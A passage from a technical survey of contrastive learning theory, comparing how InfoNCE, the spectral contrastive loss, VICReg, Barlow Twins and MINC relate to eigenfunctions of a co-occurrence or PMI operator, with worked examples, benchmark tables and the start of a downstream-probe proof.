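The second-order approximation is less accurate at low temperatures, because it requires score differences that are small relative to τ. CLIP lets τ fall to 0.01, where two candidates whose scores differ by 0.1 differ by 10 in u. The exponential of 10 is about 22,000, while the second-order formula, 1 + 10 + 10²/2, gives 61. The losses also treat dissimilar pairs differently. The squared term penalises a score far below the average as much as one far above it, but in InfoNCE a very negative score adds almost nothing to the sum, so the loss barely pushes it back up.

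Systems like CLIP cannot avoid this by raising the temperature. With unit-length embeddings, scores lie between −1 and 1, so the density ratios the model assigns to two candidates for one anchor can differ by at most a factor of e^(2/τ), which is 7.4 at τ = 1 and 55 at τ = 0.5. Representing strong dependence therefore requires a low temperature, and the expansion fails when dependence is strong.

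### The PMI operator

If InfoNCE aims at PMI, the natural counterpart of T is an operator built from PMI. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, study this operator and ask how well k-dimensional embeddings can approximate PMI. Their operator, called P here, turns a function g of one item into a function of the other:

(Pg)(x') = E[ PMI(x,x') g(x) ], with x drawn independently of x'.

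If PMI has a finite mean square over independent pairs, P has a singular value decomposition and

PMI(x,x') = σ₁ψ₁(x)φ₁(x') + σ₂ψ₂(x)φ₂(x') + …

where the ψ's are orthonormal functions of the first item and the φ's of the second. Keeping the first k terms and multiplying by τ gives a score s_k that two encoders can compute. One outputs √(τσᵢ) ψᵢ(x) in coordinate i, and the other outputs √(τσᵢ) φᵢ(x'). By Eckart-Young, no other k-dimensional score has a smaller mean squared error as an estimate of τ·PMI, and that error is τ² times the sum of the discarded σᵢ².

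The remaining step converts squared error into InfoNCE loss. The proof moves in a straight line from the ideal score to s_k. Along this path the second derivative of the loss is a variance of the score error, divided by τ. That variance is taken under the distribution q that the scores define, and the proof bounds how far q can concentrate compared with independent draws. The result is

(lowest loss with k dimensions) − (lowest loss of any score) ≤ ½ α τ e^(2B/τ) · (σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …)

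where α is an upper bound on the density ratio and B is an upper bound on the size of s_k. If σᵢ² falls like i^(−β) for some β > 1, the right side falls like k^(1−β)/(β−1). Halving the error then takes about twice as many dimensions when β = 2, and about 1.4 times as many when β = 3.

The theorem assumes that both items come from compact domains and that PMI is continuous. PMI is therefore bounded, so the density ratio is bounded away from zero. This rules out many augmentation graphs, because most pairs of views in them never occur. The constant can also be large. Because s_k is proportional to τ, B/τ is the largest absolute value of the truncated PMI, and a value of 5 already gives a constant of e^10. The rates in k hold only if this maximum does not grow with k.

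Li and colleagues then replace arbitrary functions with ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network. For any data with finite mutual information, networks with enough width and output dimensions can get arbitrarily close to the lowest loss. But the number of output dimensions in the explicit bounds can be very large. If PMI changes at most in proportion to changes in the inputs, a number of output dimensions k that grows like ε^(−d/2) is enough to reach a target error ε, where d is the smaller of the two input dimensions. For d = 100, halving the target error multiplies this k by 2⁵⁰.

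Suppose instead that each pair has one of K hidden classes, the first item x determines the class, and the two items are independent given the class. Then P has rank at most K, and K dimensions reproduce PMI exactly. The first encoder outputs the probability of each class given x, and the second outputs the log of the ratio between each class's probability given x' and its overall frequency. HaoChen and colleagues rejected this independence assumption for augmented images, but it is perhaps more plausible for an image and a caption.

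None of this shows that training finds the singular functions. The introduction of the approximation paper describes the encoders as capturing the top singular functions, but the theorem only constructs one k-dimensional score, s_k, and bounds its loss. The best k-dimensional score has a loss at least as low and may be a different function. Li and colleagues make the same point in a remark, noting that the minimiser is a projection in KL divergence and that squared error is not equivalent to InfoNCE, which is more sensitive to negatives with high scores.

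### The four-view example under InfoNCE

The four-view example, with classes A and B, shows the difference. Its PMI values are ln 2 = 0.69 for a view with itself, ln 1.6 = 0.47 for different views of one class, and ln 0.2 = −1.61 across classes. T and P have the same eigenvectors here because the example is so symmetric, but their eigenvalues differ:

| Feature | Eigenvalue of T | Eigenvalue of P |
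|---|---|---|
| constant | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| class | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| A1 versus A2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B1 versus B2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The class feature now comes first. With k = 1, truncating P keeps the class, whereas the spectral loss keeps only the constant.

The constant's eigenvalue is negative, and a single shared encoder cannot produce it. The average of f(x)ᵀf(x') over independent pairs is the squared length of the average embedding, so it is never below zero, whereas the average PMI over the same pairs is −0.51. Beyond this example, the average of log r is at most the logarithm of the average of r, which is log 1 = 0, and it is strictly below zero unless the two views are independent. A shared encoder's score therefore never exactly equals PMI when the views are dependent. Two separate encoders can produce a negative eigenvalue, since one of them can flip the sign of a coordinate.

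InfoNCE leaves a constant in the scores free, and in this case adding 0.51τ to every score cancels the negative eigenvalue and leaves three positive ones. A shared encoder with k = 3 then reaches the minimum InfoNCE loss exactly, while the spectral loss needs k = 4 to reach its minimum.

In the same example, the best k-dimensional InfoNCE score is not the truncated decomposition of P. For k = 1 the two are close: truncation gives scores of ±1.095τ, and the minimiser has ±1.099τ, the value at which the softmax assigns exactly 90% to the anchor's own class. For k = 2, truncation adds the constant, since 0.51 is the second-largest singular value. The constant shifts all scores equally, so the loss stays 0.0056τ above the minimum. Using the second dimension to separate A1 from A2 instead halves that excess, so the InfoNCE minimiser and the truncated decomposition differ even as subspaces.

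The bound is also loose here. For k = 1 it is 2.4τ, while the quantity it bounds is only 0.37τ when every pair gets the same score. Much of the looseness comes from counting the constant function's eigenvalue as an error. The proof first bounds a variance, which ignores the constant, then replaces it with a mean square. Stopping at the variance reduces the bound to 0.06τ.

### A graph that a shared encoder cannot fit

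Even with the free constant, a shared encoder cannot always reach the InfoNCE optimum. In the three-view graph of the previous section, the density ratio is 2 when view 1 or view 3 is paired with itself, 0 between views 1 and 3 because they never form a pair, and 1 for all other pairs.

Suppose the scores match every ratio except the one for views 1 and 3. The squared distance between the embeddings of views 1 and 2 is then s(1,1) + s(2,2) − 2s(1,2) = τ ln 2, and the distance between views 2 and 3 is the same. The triangle inequality limits how far apart the embeddings of views 1 and 3 can be, so the scores imply a density ratio of at least 0.5 for that pair, while the true ratio is 0. Adding dimensions does not help, because the triangle inequality holds in any dimension.

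The spectral loss can fit this graph with k = 2. The embeddings (1.41, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41) reproduce every density ratio, because views 1 and 3 can have perpendicular embeddings.

The limitation comes from sharing the encoder. Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that two separate encoders can approximate any joint distribution of two modalities, under mild conditions that include finite mutual information. This also holds for unit-length embeddings if the temperature is learnable. The result allows the embedding dimension k to grow, and it does not show which features the encoders would keep when k is small.

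### Different subspaces from the same data

In the four-view example T and P share eigenvectors, so it is fair to ask whether the losses ever disagree about real features and not just the constant. They do when some views are much rarer than others. Take two common views, C1 and C2, each making up 45% of the data, and two rare ones, R1 and R2, each making up 5%. Each row gives the probabilities of an anchor's partner:

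| Anchor | C1 | C2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| C2 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| R1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| R2 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The eigenvalues of T are 1 for the constant, 0.90 for common versus rare, 0.89 for R1 versus R2, and 0.69 for C1 versus C2. With k = 3, the spectral loss drops the last feature, so C1 and C2 get the same embedding and no probe can tell them apart, although they make up 90% of the data.

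For P, the contrast between C1 and C2 has singular value 0.78, while the contrast between R1 and R2 has only 0.22. The constant and the common-rare contrast mix into two features with singular values 0.78 and 0.63. Truncating P at k = 3 therefore merges R1 with R2 and keeps C1 and C2 apart.

Adding a constant of about 1.09τ to τ·PMI produces a matrix of rank 3 with no negative eigenvalues, so one shared encoder with k = 3 reaches the lowest possible InfoNCE loss and gives all four views different embeddings.

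The order changes because of the logarithm. The density ratio of R1 with itself is 18. The spectral loss uses the squared ratio, 324, which contributes 0.81 to the total E[r²] even after weighting by 0.05 × 0.05. The corresponding PMI is 2.9, and its square, weighted the same way, contributes 0.02 to the total for PMI. The spectral loss therefore gives more weight to rare views with very reliable partners, while InfoNCE gives more to distinctions among common views, and which is better depends on the labels.

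Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that in a simplified finite model of contrastive training, two learners with different contrastive objectives agree, for large samples, on the order of distances between items but not on the geometry. This is because each learns a different increasing function of the same relation. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions within the model. Results on trained networks, which fall outside the theorem's assumptions, contradicted several of the predictions, so such networks may not agree even on order.

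### InfoNCE as spectral clustering on a similarity graph

The title of a 2024 conference paper claims a much closer connection. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering on Similarity Graph*, take n objects, a matrix π of the probabilities that augmentation pairs them, and embeddings z of unit length. For such embeddings the inner product equals 1 minus half the squared distance, so InfoNCE is unchanged if distances replace inner products. It then splits into an attraction term and a repulsion term:

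Σ πᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / (2τ) + Σᵢ log Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp( −‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / (2τ) ).

The attraction term is, up to a factor, tr(ZᵀLZ), where the rows of Z are the embeddings and L is the Laplacian of π. L has each object's total edge weight on the diagonal and the negated edge weights elsewhere. Ordinary spectral clustering minimises the same trace.

This rewriting is exact when the loss runs over all n objects, but the equivalence depends on how spectral clustering is defined. The ordinary method requires the columns of Z to be orthonormal, and that constraint makes the solution a set of eigenvectors. Tan and colleagues define spectral clustering as minimising tr(ZᵀLZ) plus any regularisation term, and the repulsion term counts as one. Without a regulariser, the best embedding puts every object at the same point. The solution therefore depends on the regulariser, and the theorem does not show that the repulsion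 term leads to eigenvectors.

The definition also covers the spectral contrastive loss, since −2f(x)ᵀf(x⁺) is a squared distance minus two squared lengths, and the rest can go into the regulariser. InfoNCE with unnormalised embeddings fits the definition in the same way. But the two losses keep different subspaces in the example with common and rare views. Tan and colleagues show that InfoNCE pulls together objects joined by heavy edges, as spectral clustering does, but they don't show that it computes the same features.

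Tan and colleagues' extension to CLIP connects each image to its caption in a graph of the training pairs. Ten dog pictures that share the caption "dog" would form a cluster, but the researchers acknowledge that the graph may have a huge number of isolated edges. Attraction along isolated edges cannot group different dogs, and they credit that grouping to the encoders' prior knowledge.

They also trained SimCLR with other ways of turning distances into similarities. Adding a kernel based on squared distance to one based on plain distance raised linear-probe accuracy after 400 epochs from 90.6% to 91.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.3% to 68.6% on CIFAR-100. Both datasets consist of small labelled photographs. This is evidence that the form of the similarity matters, but it does not test whether the embeddings are eigenvectors.

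A similar issue affects *UniCon* (Sui, Wang and Do, 2026), a method for aligning two modalities without long gradient training. For encoders that are single matrices, with a penalty on the product of the two matrices, *UniCon* expresses the solution through the top singular vectors of a weighted covariance matrix. The weights depend on the current scores, so this matrix, unlike T or P, is not determined by the data alone and changes as the encoders change.

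### Kernel PCA on the learned scores

Johnson and colleagues connect InfoNCE to the eigenfunctions of T more exactly by treating the exponential as part of the model instead of part of the loss. The model's similarity is then K(x,x') = exp(s(x,x')/τ). If the model is unrestricted, InfoNCE is minimized when K equals the density ratio r, up to the free constant. They call r the positive-pair kernel. A kernel is a similarity that equals an inner product in some feature space, possibly an infinite-dimensional one.

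Kernel PCA finds the directions of greatest variance in that feature space using only the values of the kernel. Johnson and colleagues prove that kernel PCA on r over the whole population gives, up to rotation, the rescaled eigenfunctions √γᵢ φᵢ that minimise the spectral loss.

This equivalence holds for the output of kernel PCA, not for the encoder's own outputs. In the four-view example, the best shared encoder with k = 3 has one class coordinate, two small within-class coordinates, and no constant. Exponentiating its scores gives a matrix of rank 4. Kernel PCA on that matrix recovers the constant, the class, and the two within-class directions, with eigenvalues in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.1 : 0.1. A linear probe on the encoder's three coordinates is therefore a different classifier from one on kernel PCA features. Johnson and colleagues' theorem on the optimality of the top eigenspace applies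 to probes on kernel PCA features, so it does not directly cover the usual practice of probing the encoder.

They tested the recovery on two synthetic tasks where they could compute r exactly. In one, each positive pair consists of two grid points from the same rectangle. The other is their MNIST task from the previous section, with the digits also rotated or shifted. They trained several models, ran kernel PCA on the learned similarities, and measured the squared correlation of each recovered function with the true eigenfunctions. With enough tuning, quite different models recovered the eigenfunctions well. On the grid task, both InfoNCE and the spectral loss produced good models with unit-length embeddings and an exponential kernel, although the spectral loss needed extra tuning to keep training stable.

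Accuracy fell when Johnson and colleagues reduced the number of output dimensions, forced the embeddings of a plain inner-product model to a fixed length, or removed a learned constant from the exponent of the unit-length models, as SimCLR implicitly does. On MNIST, weaker augmentation also reduced the number of eigenfunctions they recovered. The same trend appeared when they applied kernel PCA to the exact r, so part of the cause may be that many eigenvalues lie close to 1 under weak augmentation, which makes them hard to separate. But for some models, the predicted relation between eigenvalues and the change of a feature within a pair also began to fail. Johnson and colleagues point out that standard image augmentations may put real training in this regime.

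## Do other losses find the same subspace, and how well does each train?

InfoNCE and the spectral loss belong to the same family of contrastive losses and differ in how they transform the density ratio. Some methods that use no negatives also learn the top eigenfunctions of T, but scale them differently. In image benchmarks, these losses mostly differ in accuracy by a point or two, which is less than the effect of the training recipe.

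### One family of contrastive losses

An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function of their ratio r. We write h for the convex function, with h(1) = 0, because f is the encoder. The divergence between positive and independent pairs is the average of h(r) over independent pairs. Choosing h(r) = r log r gives the mutual information, and h(r) = (r − 1)²/2 gives half the chi-squared divergence.

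Lin and Mei turn every such divergence into a loss:

R(s) = −E[s(x,x⁺)] + min over a of E[ h\*(s(x,x⁻) − a(x)) + a(x) ]

where h\*(t) is the largest value of ut − h(u) over all u. The offset a(x) can differ for each anchor, which gives every member of the family the free constant that InfoNCE has. For h(r) = r log r, minimising over the offset leaves

R(s) = −E[s(x,x⁺)] + E[ log E exp(s(x,x⁻)) ],

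which is InfoNCE with unlimited negatives and scores already divided by τ. For the chi-squared case, the best offset is the anchor's average score, and the result is Lin and Mei's centred loss. Other choices of h may have no formula for the best offset. *f-MICL* (2024) uses an earlier version of the family with the offset fixed at zero, and its chi-squared member is the spectral contrastive loss.

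With no limit on k, the best score is s = h′(r) + a(x). The derivative h′ of a convex function never decreases, so all strictly convex members rank an anchor's candidates in the same order. They disagree about how far apart the candidates should be. The α-divergences, a subfamily with one parameter, run from mutual information at α = 1 to chi-squared at α = 2:

| Density ratio r | Best score, α = 1 (log r) | α = 1.5 (2√r − 2) | α = 2 (r − 1) |
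|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.11 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 18 | 2.89 | 6.49 | 17 |

The columns are nearly equal when r is close to 1. When r is large and k is small, a larger α uses more of the k dimensions for rare pairs, as in the comparison of the spectral loss with InfoNCE. Only α = 2 turns the problem into the least-squares fit that the Eckart-Young theorem solves.

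The two main members, the chi-squared loss and InfoNCE, also behave differently in small batches. Lin and Mei estimate the chi-squared loss without bias from two negatives per anchor, because half the squared difference between two scores is an unbiased estimate of their variance. InfoNCE approaches its population form only as the number of negatives grows. Lin and Mei's bound on downstream error covers both losses.

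### Losses without negatives

VICReg and Barlow Twins are two popular methods that never compare an image with a negative. Their connection to the spectral loss becomes clear after some rearranging. Let C = E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ], the k×k matrix of average products between the embedding's coordinates. Expanding the squared score gives E[s(x,x⁻)²] = ‖C‖². The average squared distance between partners is 2 tr C − 2E[s(x,x⁺)], where tr C is the sum of the diagonal of C. Substituting both into the spectral loss gives

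L = E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + ‖C − I‖² − k.

The loss therefore pulls partners together while pushing C towards the identity matrix I, which it equals when the embedding coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1. In the four-view example with k = 2, the terms sum to 0.32 + 0.04 − 2 = −1.64, as before. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the spectral loss as "both sample-contrastive and dimension-contrastive".

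VICReg combines the same ingredients with adjustable weights. It penalises distance between partners, any coordinate whose standard deviation falls below 1, and any covariance between coordinates. Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, solve a slightly simplified version exactly. They replace the one-sided penalty on the standard deviation with a squared penalty on the variance, and give the variance and covariance terms equal weight. In the notation used here, their loss is

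w E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + ‖C − I‖²,

where C is now the covariance matrix and w is the weight on keeping partners close. The minimiser uses the top k eigenfunctions other than the constant, and gives the i-th a variance of 1 − w(1 − γᵢ). At w = 1 the variance is γᵢ, which is also the answer for the centred spectral loss. Changing w never changes the order of the features, but it changes their size. In the four-view example, the class feature (γ = 0.8) and the within-class features (γ = 0.1) have these variances:

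| Weight w | Class feature | Within-class features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 |

At w = 2 the formula for the within-class features turns negative, so the minimiser drops them even if k is large enough to include them. Balestriero and LeCun recommend a small w when positive pairs fit the downstream task poorly, because a small w lets the embedding keep more of the features that the pairs would suppress.

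If C must equal the identity exactly, the problem becomes Laplacian eigenmaps, a classical method that gives connected points nearby coordinates. This constraint is the orthonormality condition missing from Tan and colleagues' account of InfoNCE.

Balestriero and LeCun define their graph on the training set. Like any such graph, it has tied eigenvalues, so their formula does not determine which features a network will learn. The calculation above avoids this by using the population operator T. Balestriero and LeCun also conclude that all the methods they study, including SimCLR, learn the top singular vectors of the pair graph. That conclusion does not extend to InfoNCE with small k on a weighted graph, which gave a different subspace in the example with common and rare views.

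Barlow Twins correlates each coordinate of one view's embedding with each coordinate of its partner's. It pushes the k diagonal entries towards 1 and, with weight λ, the others towards 0. Balestriero and LeCun connect it to canonical correlation analysis. For orthonormal eigenfunctions, the diagonal entries are the γᵢ and the rest are zero. However, a weak penalty on the off-diagonal entries can break the correspondence. In the four-view example with k = 2 and centred features, when λ is below about 0.19, the lowest-loss solution puts the class feature in both coordinates, so the second dimension adds no information. Its loss is 0.08 + 1.28λ, compared with 0.85 for learning the class feature and one within-class feature.

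### One operator behind many methods

Zhai and colleagues extend the argument beyond pairs of views. Their contexture theory starts from an input and a "context" variable that occurs with it. The context can be an augmented view, a class label, a neighbour in a graph or the output of another model. The expectation operator H takes a function g of the context and returns its average given the input:

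(Hg)(x̄) = E[ g(context) | x̄ ].

For augmentation, x̄ is a photograph and the context is one of its views. Averaging over a photograph's views and then over the photographs that could have produced a given view is the same as averaging over that view's partners. So T = H\*H, where H\* is the second averaging step, and the singular values of H are √γᵢ. Zhai and colleagues prove that the centred spectral loss and the version with C = I both recover the top k nonconstant singular functions. The embedding of a whole photograph is the average of its views' embeddings.

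The same operator describes some kinds of supervised learning. When a network predicts class labels with squared error and the classes are equally large, its last hidden layer spans the top singular functions of H for the label context. When the classes are unequal, the loss gives more weight to larger ones. Zhai and colleagues correct this by dividing each example's error by the square root of its class frequency.

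In other methods, the loss adds its own weighting to the operator. A denoising autoencoder, which reconstructs an image from a corrupted copy, weights features by inner products between the original images. A feature then ranks high only if it also accounts for a lot of variation in the pixels. So all these methods learn from one operator only if that operator can include a weighting that depends on the loss. The theorem on self-supervised losses does not cover InfoNCE.

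### Where the minimisers differ

The losses with exact solutions share a subspace, apart from the constant, but not a geometry:

| Loss | Mean square of feature i | Constant function | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | γᵢ | uses one dimension | rotation |
| Centred spectral | γᵢ | not learned | rotation and shift |
| Squared VICReg | 1 − w(1 − γᵢ) | not learned | rotation and shift |
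| C fixed at I | 1 | not learned | rotation and shift |

None of this affects the best possible linear probe with an intercept, as long as no feature shrinks to zero, but it does affect any method that uses distances. Suppose the four-view embedding keeps all three nonconstant features. Under the centred spectral loss, the squared distance between A1 and A2 is 0.8, and between A1 and B1 it is 3.6. With C = I, both squared distances are 8. A nearest-neighbour classifier would succeed with the first embedding but could not tell the classes apart with the second, while a linear probe would separate them perfectly with either.

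### Benchmarks for the spectral loss

HaoChen and colleagues tested the spectral loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They compared it with their own runs of SimCLR and SimSiam. SimSiam uses no negatives and trains the network to predict one view's embedding from the other's, with the gradient blocked through the target.

Their encoder has a standard image network (the backbone), a small projection network, and a final step that limits each embedding's length to √μ, so no score can exceed μ. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent after 200 and 800 epochs (passes through the training images).

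| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 / 800 | CIFAR-100, 200 / 800 | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 / 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 83.73 / 90.60 | 54.74 / 63.88 | 43.30 / 48.12 |
| SimSiam | 87.54 / 91.40 | 61.56 / 65.87 | 34.82 / 46.76 |
| Spectral, μ = 1 | 86.47 / 92.07 | 59.13 / 65.52 | 28.76 / 40.82 |
| Spectral, μ = 3 | 87.72 / 91.84 | 61.05 / 66.18 | 40.06 / 49.86 |
| Spectral, μ = 10 | 88.66 / 91.01 | 62.45 / 65.16 | 41.30 / 47.84 |

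The main results table of HaoChen and colleagues reports only the best μ for each dataset and training length. With μ chosen this way, the spectral loss beats both baselines in six of nine comparisons, including all three at 800 epochs. A fixed μ = 3 also wins all three at 800 epochs, so that result does not depend on choosing μ separately for each dataset. The choice can still matter, since on Tiny-ImageNet μ = 1 is 12.5 points behind μ = 10 after 200 epochs. A low cap can rule out the minimiser, as with SimCLR's unit-length embeddings, because the squared length of the ideal embedding averages γ₁ + … + γ_k, which is at least 1 and can be much larger. The best μ also changes with training length, with μ = 10 best on all three datasets at 200 epochs and on none at 800.

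On ImageNet, the spectral loss reached 66.97% accuracy after 100 epochs with a batch size of 384. HaoChen and colleagues compared this with figures from the paper that introduced SimSiam: 66.5% for SimCLR, 66.5% for BYOL, 67.4% for MoCo v2 and 68.1% for SimSiam. BYOL resembles SimSiam but takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the network. MoCo v2 is a contrastive method that also uses such a copy. The spectral loss was competitive, ranking third of the five, without a large batch, a second copy of the network or a blocked gradient.

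These accuracies do not directly test the theorem, which describes the output of the projection network. HaoChen and colleagues, like the SimCLR researchers, trained their probes on the backbone's output. The projection is nonlinear, so even if its output spanned the top eigenspace exactly, the backbone's features might not.

### The spectral loss without pairwise comparisons

The spectral loss compares every item with every other item in the batch, which can make its gradients noisy. Guo, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Learning via Non-Contrastive Mutual Information*, remove these comparisons by writing

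E[s(x,x⁻)²] = E[ f(x)ᵀ Λ f(x) ], with Λ = E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ].

Each embedding is now compared with Λ, a k×k summary of the others. Their method, MINC, keeps Λ as a moving average over recent batches. It follows power iteration, a standard way to compute eigenvectors that repeatedly applies a matrix and makes the results orthogonal again. To approximate the second step with little computation, MINC sets the entries of Λ above the diagonal to zero. Each coordinate is then pushed to be orthogonal only to the coordinates on one side of it, which in the ideal case also removes the freedom to rotate the embedding. Like BYOL, MINC takes part of its input from a slowly updated copy of the network.

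Guo and colleagues trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet, with one run per setting. They took the results for the other methods from earlier papers. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent for a standard ResNet-50 and for one twice as wide.

| Method | Batch size | ResNet-50 | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 512 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| MINC | 512 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Spectral | 1,408 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
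| MINC | 1,408 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| Spectral | 4,096 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| MINC | 4,096 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| SimCLR | | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| SimSiam | | 71.3 | |
| BYOL, linear predictor | | 71.5 | |
| BYOL | | 74.3 | 77.4 |

MINC beat the spectral loss by 0.9 to 1.2 points in all six comparisons, which is good evidence of a small gain even though each result comes from a single run. The evidence that lower variance causes the gain is weaker. If noise from pairwise comparisons were the main problem, the spectral loss should do much worse with small batches. But with the standard network, both losses dropped only 0.3 points when the batch shrank from 4,096 to 512. With a network twice as wide, SimCLR beat both.

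Without the triangular step and the slowly updated copy, MINC's embeddings collapsed to nearly a constant, which the original spectral loss does not reward. The triangular step alone prevented collapse, and adding the copy improved accuracy further. When Guo and colleagues varied α, α = 2, the chi-squared case, worked best. The value 1.5 came close, values nearer 1 did worse, and 2.5 made training unstable. This does not show that chi-squared is better than InfoNCE, because MINC transforms the score so that the second term is always a squared inner product. The best inner product is then proportional to r^(α/2), which at α = 1 is not InfoNCE's target. Guo and colleagues note that *f-MICL*, which handles the score differently, found much smaller differences between divergences.

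MINC is closely related to BYOL with a linear predictor, which is also a form of power iteration but updates Λ by a different rule. The two have similar accuracy. The usual BYOL, with a nonlinear predictor, is about three points more accurate, and this theory does not explain why. Dai and colleagues add that MINC and BYOL allow unbiased gradient estimates at any batch size, unlike VICReg and Barlow Twins. VICReg, for example, squares a covariance matrix estimated from the batch, and the estimation noise inflates the square. MINC's moving average has a different bias because it includes embeddings from earlier versions of the network. Guo and colleagues got the best results when each update kept 80% of the old average.

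Comparing results across papers is a poor way to judge the losses themselves. BYOL with a ResNet-50 reaches 66.5% in the table of HaoChen and colleagues, 74.3% in that of Guo and colleagues, and only 62.5% in *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026), where all methods share one training pipeline. The method and network are the same, so the spread of nearly 12 points must come from the rest of the training recipe.

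### Do trained networks match the computed eigenfunctions?

Probe accuracy cannot show whether a network has found the top eigenspace, because a different subspace might classify equally well. A direct test needs the eigenfunctions, which are unknown for natural photographs, so researchers have used small problems, such as the synthetic tasks of Johnson and colleagues.

Balestriero and LeCun optimised the embeddings of 512 points directly, without a network, to minimise the simplified VICReg loss. Gradient descent from random starting points reached the loss that their formula predicts. The optimisation can therefore succeed, but the experiment doesn't test what a network can represent.

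Zhai and colleagues did train networks, using the abalone dataset, a table of shellfish measurements. They defined the context of each animal as one of its 30 nearest neighbours, computed the top 128 eigenfunctions exactly, and trained fully connected networks with VICReg to produce 128 outputs. They measured the match by canonical correlation, which ignores any invertible mixing of the outputs, and averaged it over 15 random initialisations. For well-chosen widths and depths the match reached 0.9, where 1 means identical subspaces. A second measure, the overlap between each point's ten nearest neighbours in the two embeddings, exceeded 0.8.

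Larger networks matched better only up to a point, and with three hidden layers the best width was 512. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, so Zhai and colleagues suspect that larger networks are harder to optimise in the same number of epochs. They also predict diminishing returns from enlarging a model that is already close to the top eigenspace. The experiment supports the eigenfunction account for VICReg on a small table of data, where every point has neighbours in the training set. Photographs are a harder case because the network itself has to connect the images.

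## Why would the top eigenspace suit a downstream classifier?

The contrastive loss doesn't use class labels, so any guarantee for a linear probe needs an assumption that links positive pairs to labels. Early theory relied on the assumption that the two examples in a positive pair are independent given their class. The spectral argument requires only that they usually share a label, which is much easier to defend for two crops of one photograph.

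### Independence given the class

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar et al., 2019) assumes that each positive pair, x and x⁺, consists of two separate draws from a randomly chosen hidden class c. A negative comes from a freshly drawn class c'. The downstream task is to tell two randomly chosen hidden classes apart, and the classifier compares f(x) with the average embedding of each class, μ_c and μ_c'.

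With one negative, the loss for an anchor is ℓ(f(x)ᵀ(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))), where ℓ is a convex function such as the hinge loss, with ℓ(0) = 1. Now fix x and average over its partner and the negative. Under the assumption, the partner is simply a random member of the class, so its average embedding is μ_c, and the negative's is μ_c'. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The contrastive loss is therefore at least the average of ℓ(f(x)ᵀ(μ_c − μ_c')), which is the classifier's own loss whenever the two classes differ. When they coincide, the term is ℓ(0) = 1. If this happens with probability δ, then

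classifier loss ≤ (contrastive loss − δ) / (1 − δ).

With 100 equally common classes, δ is 0.01, and a contrastive loss of 0.30 guarantees an average classifier loss of at most 0.293.

The step that replaces the partner with its class average fails for crops, because the partner shows the same dog, not a typical one. An encoder could give every photograph its own unrelated direction, match crops almost perfectly, and reveal nothing about classes. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem in their image experiments by using two different CIFAR-100 images from the same class as each positive pair. The averages-based classifier reached 92.0% accuracy on two-class tasks and 79.4% on five-class tasks, compared with 95.9% and 89.8% for a network trained with labels. These results support the theorem when its assumption holds by construction, but not for augmented views.

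*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption by making the hidden classes finer than the labels. Two views may be nearly independent given a specific type of car, even if they are far from independent given "car". The co-occurrence operator shows what this costs. With K hidden classes and independence,

r(x,x') = Σ_c p(c|x) p(c|x') / p(c),

so T, like the PMI operator in the same setting, has rank at most K, and K dimensions are enough to contain every function p(c|x). A probe can then read off the class probabilities directly. But finer classes mean a larger K. In the extreme case each photograph is its own class. Independence then holds exactly, because augmentation draws the two views separately, but K is the number of possible photographs. HaoChen and colleagues consider this hidden variable too complex for the earlier guarantees to be meaningful. *Empirical Evaluation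 and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022), a survey, describes relaxing the independence assumption as the main concern of theoretical work on contrastive learning.

HaoChen and colleagues relate their assumption to the older one through the random walk from view to partner. The older theory requires the walk's position after one step to be independent of its starting view, given the class. Theirs roughly requires this after some number of steps, with the walk still likely to be in its original class. In the four-view example with classes A and B, two steps nearly erase the within-class features, and the walk is still in its original class 82% of the time.

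### Labels that rarely change within a pair

Let g be a function of a view that encodes a label, for instance 1 for class A and 0 for class B. Call its mean square, E[g²], its energy. Expand g in the eigenfunctions of T:

g = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, with cᵢ = E[g φᵢ].

The eigenfunctions are orthonormal, so the energy is the sum of the cᵢ². The best approximation from the top k eigenfunctions keeps the first k terms, and its mean squared error is the energy in the remaining terms. The spectral argument bounds this error:

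c²ₖ₊₁ + c²ₖ₊₂ + … ≤ E[(g(x) − g(x⁺))²] / (2(1 − γₖ₊₁)).

The proof takes three steps.

1. The average of g(x)g(x⁺) over positive pairs equals E[g · Tg], because T averages over partners. Since T multiplies each φᵢ by γᵢ, this is Σ γᵢcᵢ².
2. Expanding the square gives E[(g(x) − g(x⁺))²] = 2E[g²] − 2E[g(x)g(x⁺)] = 2 Σ (1 − γᵢ)cᵢ².
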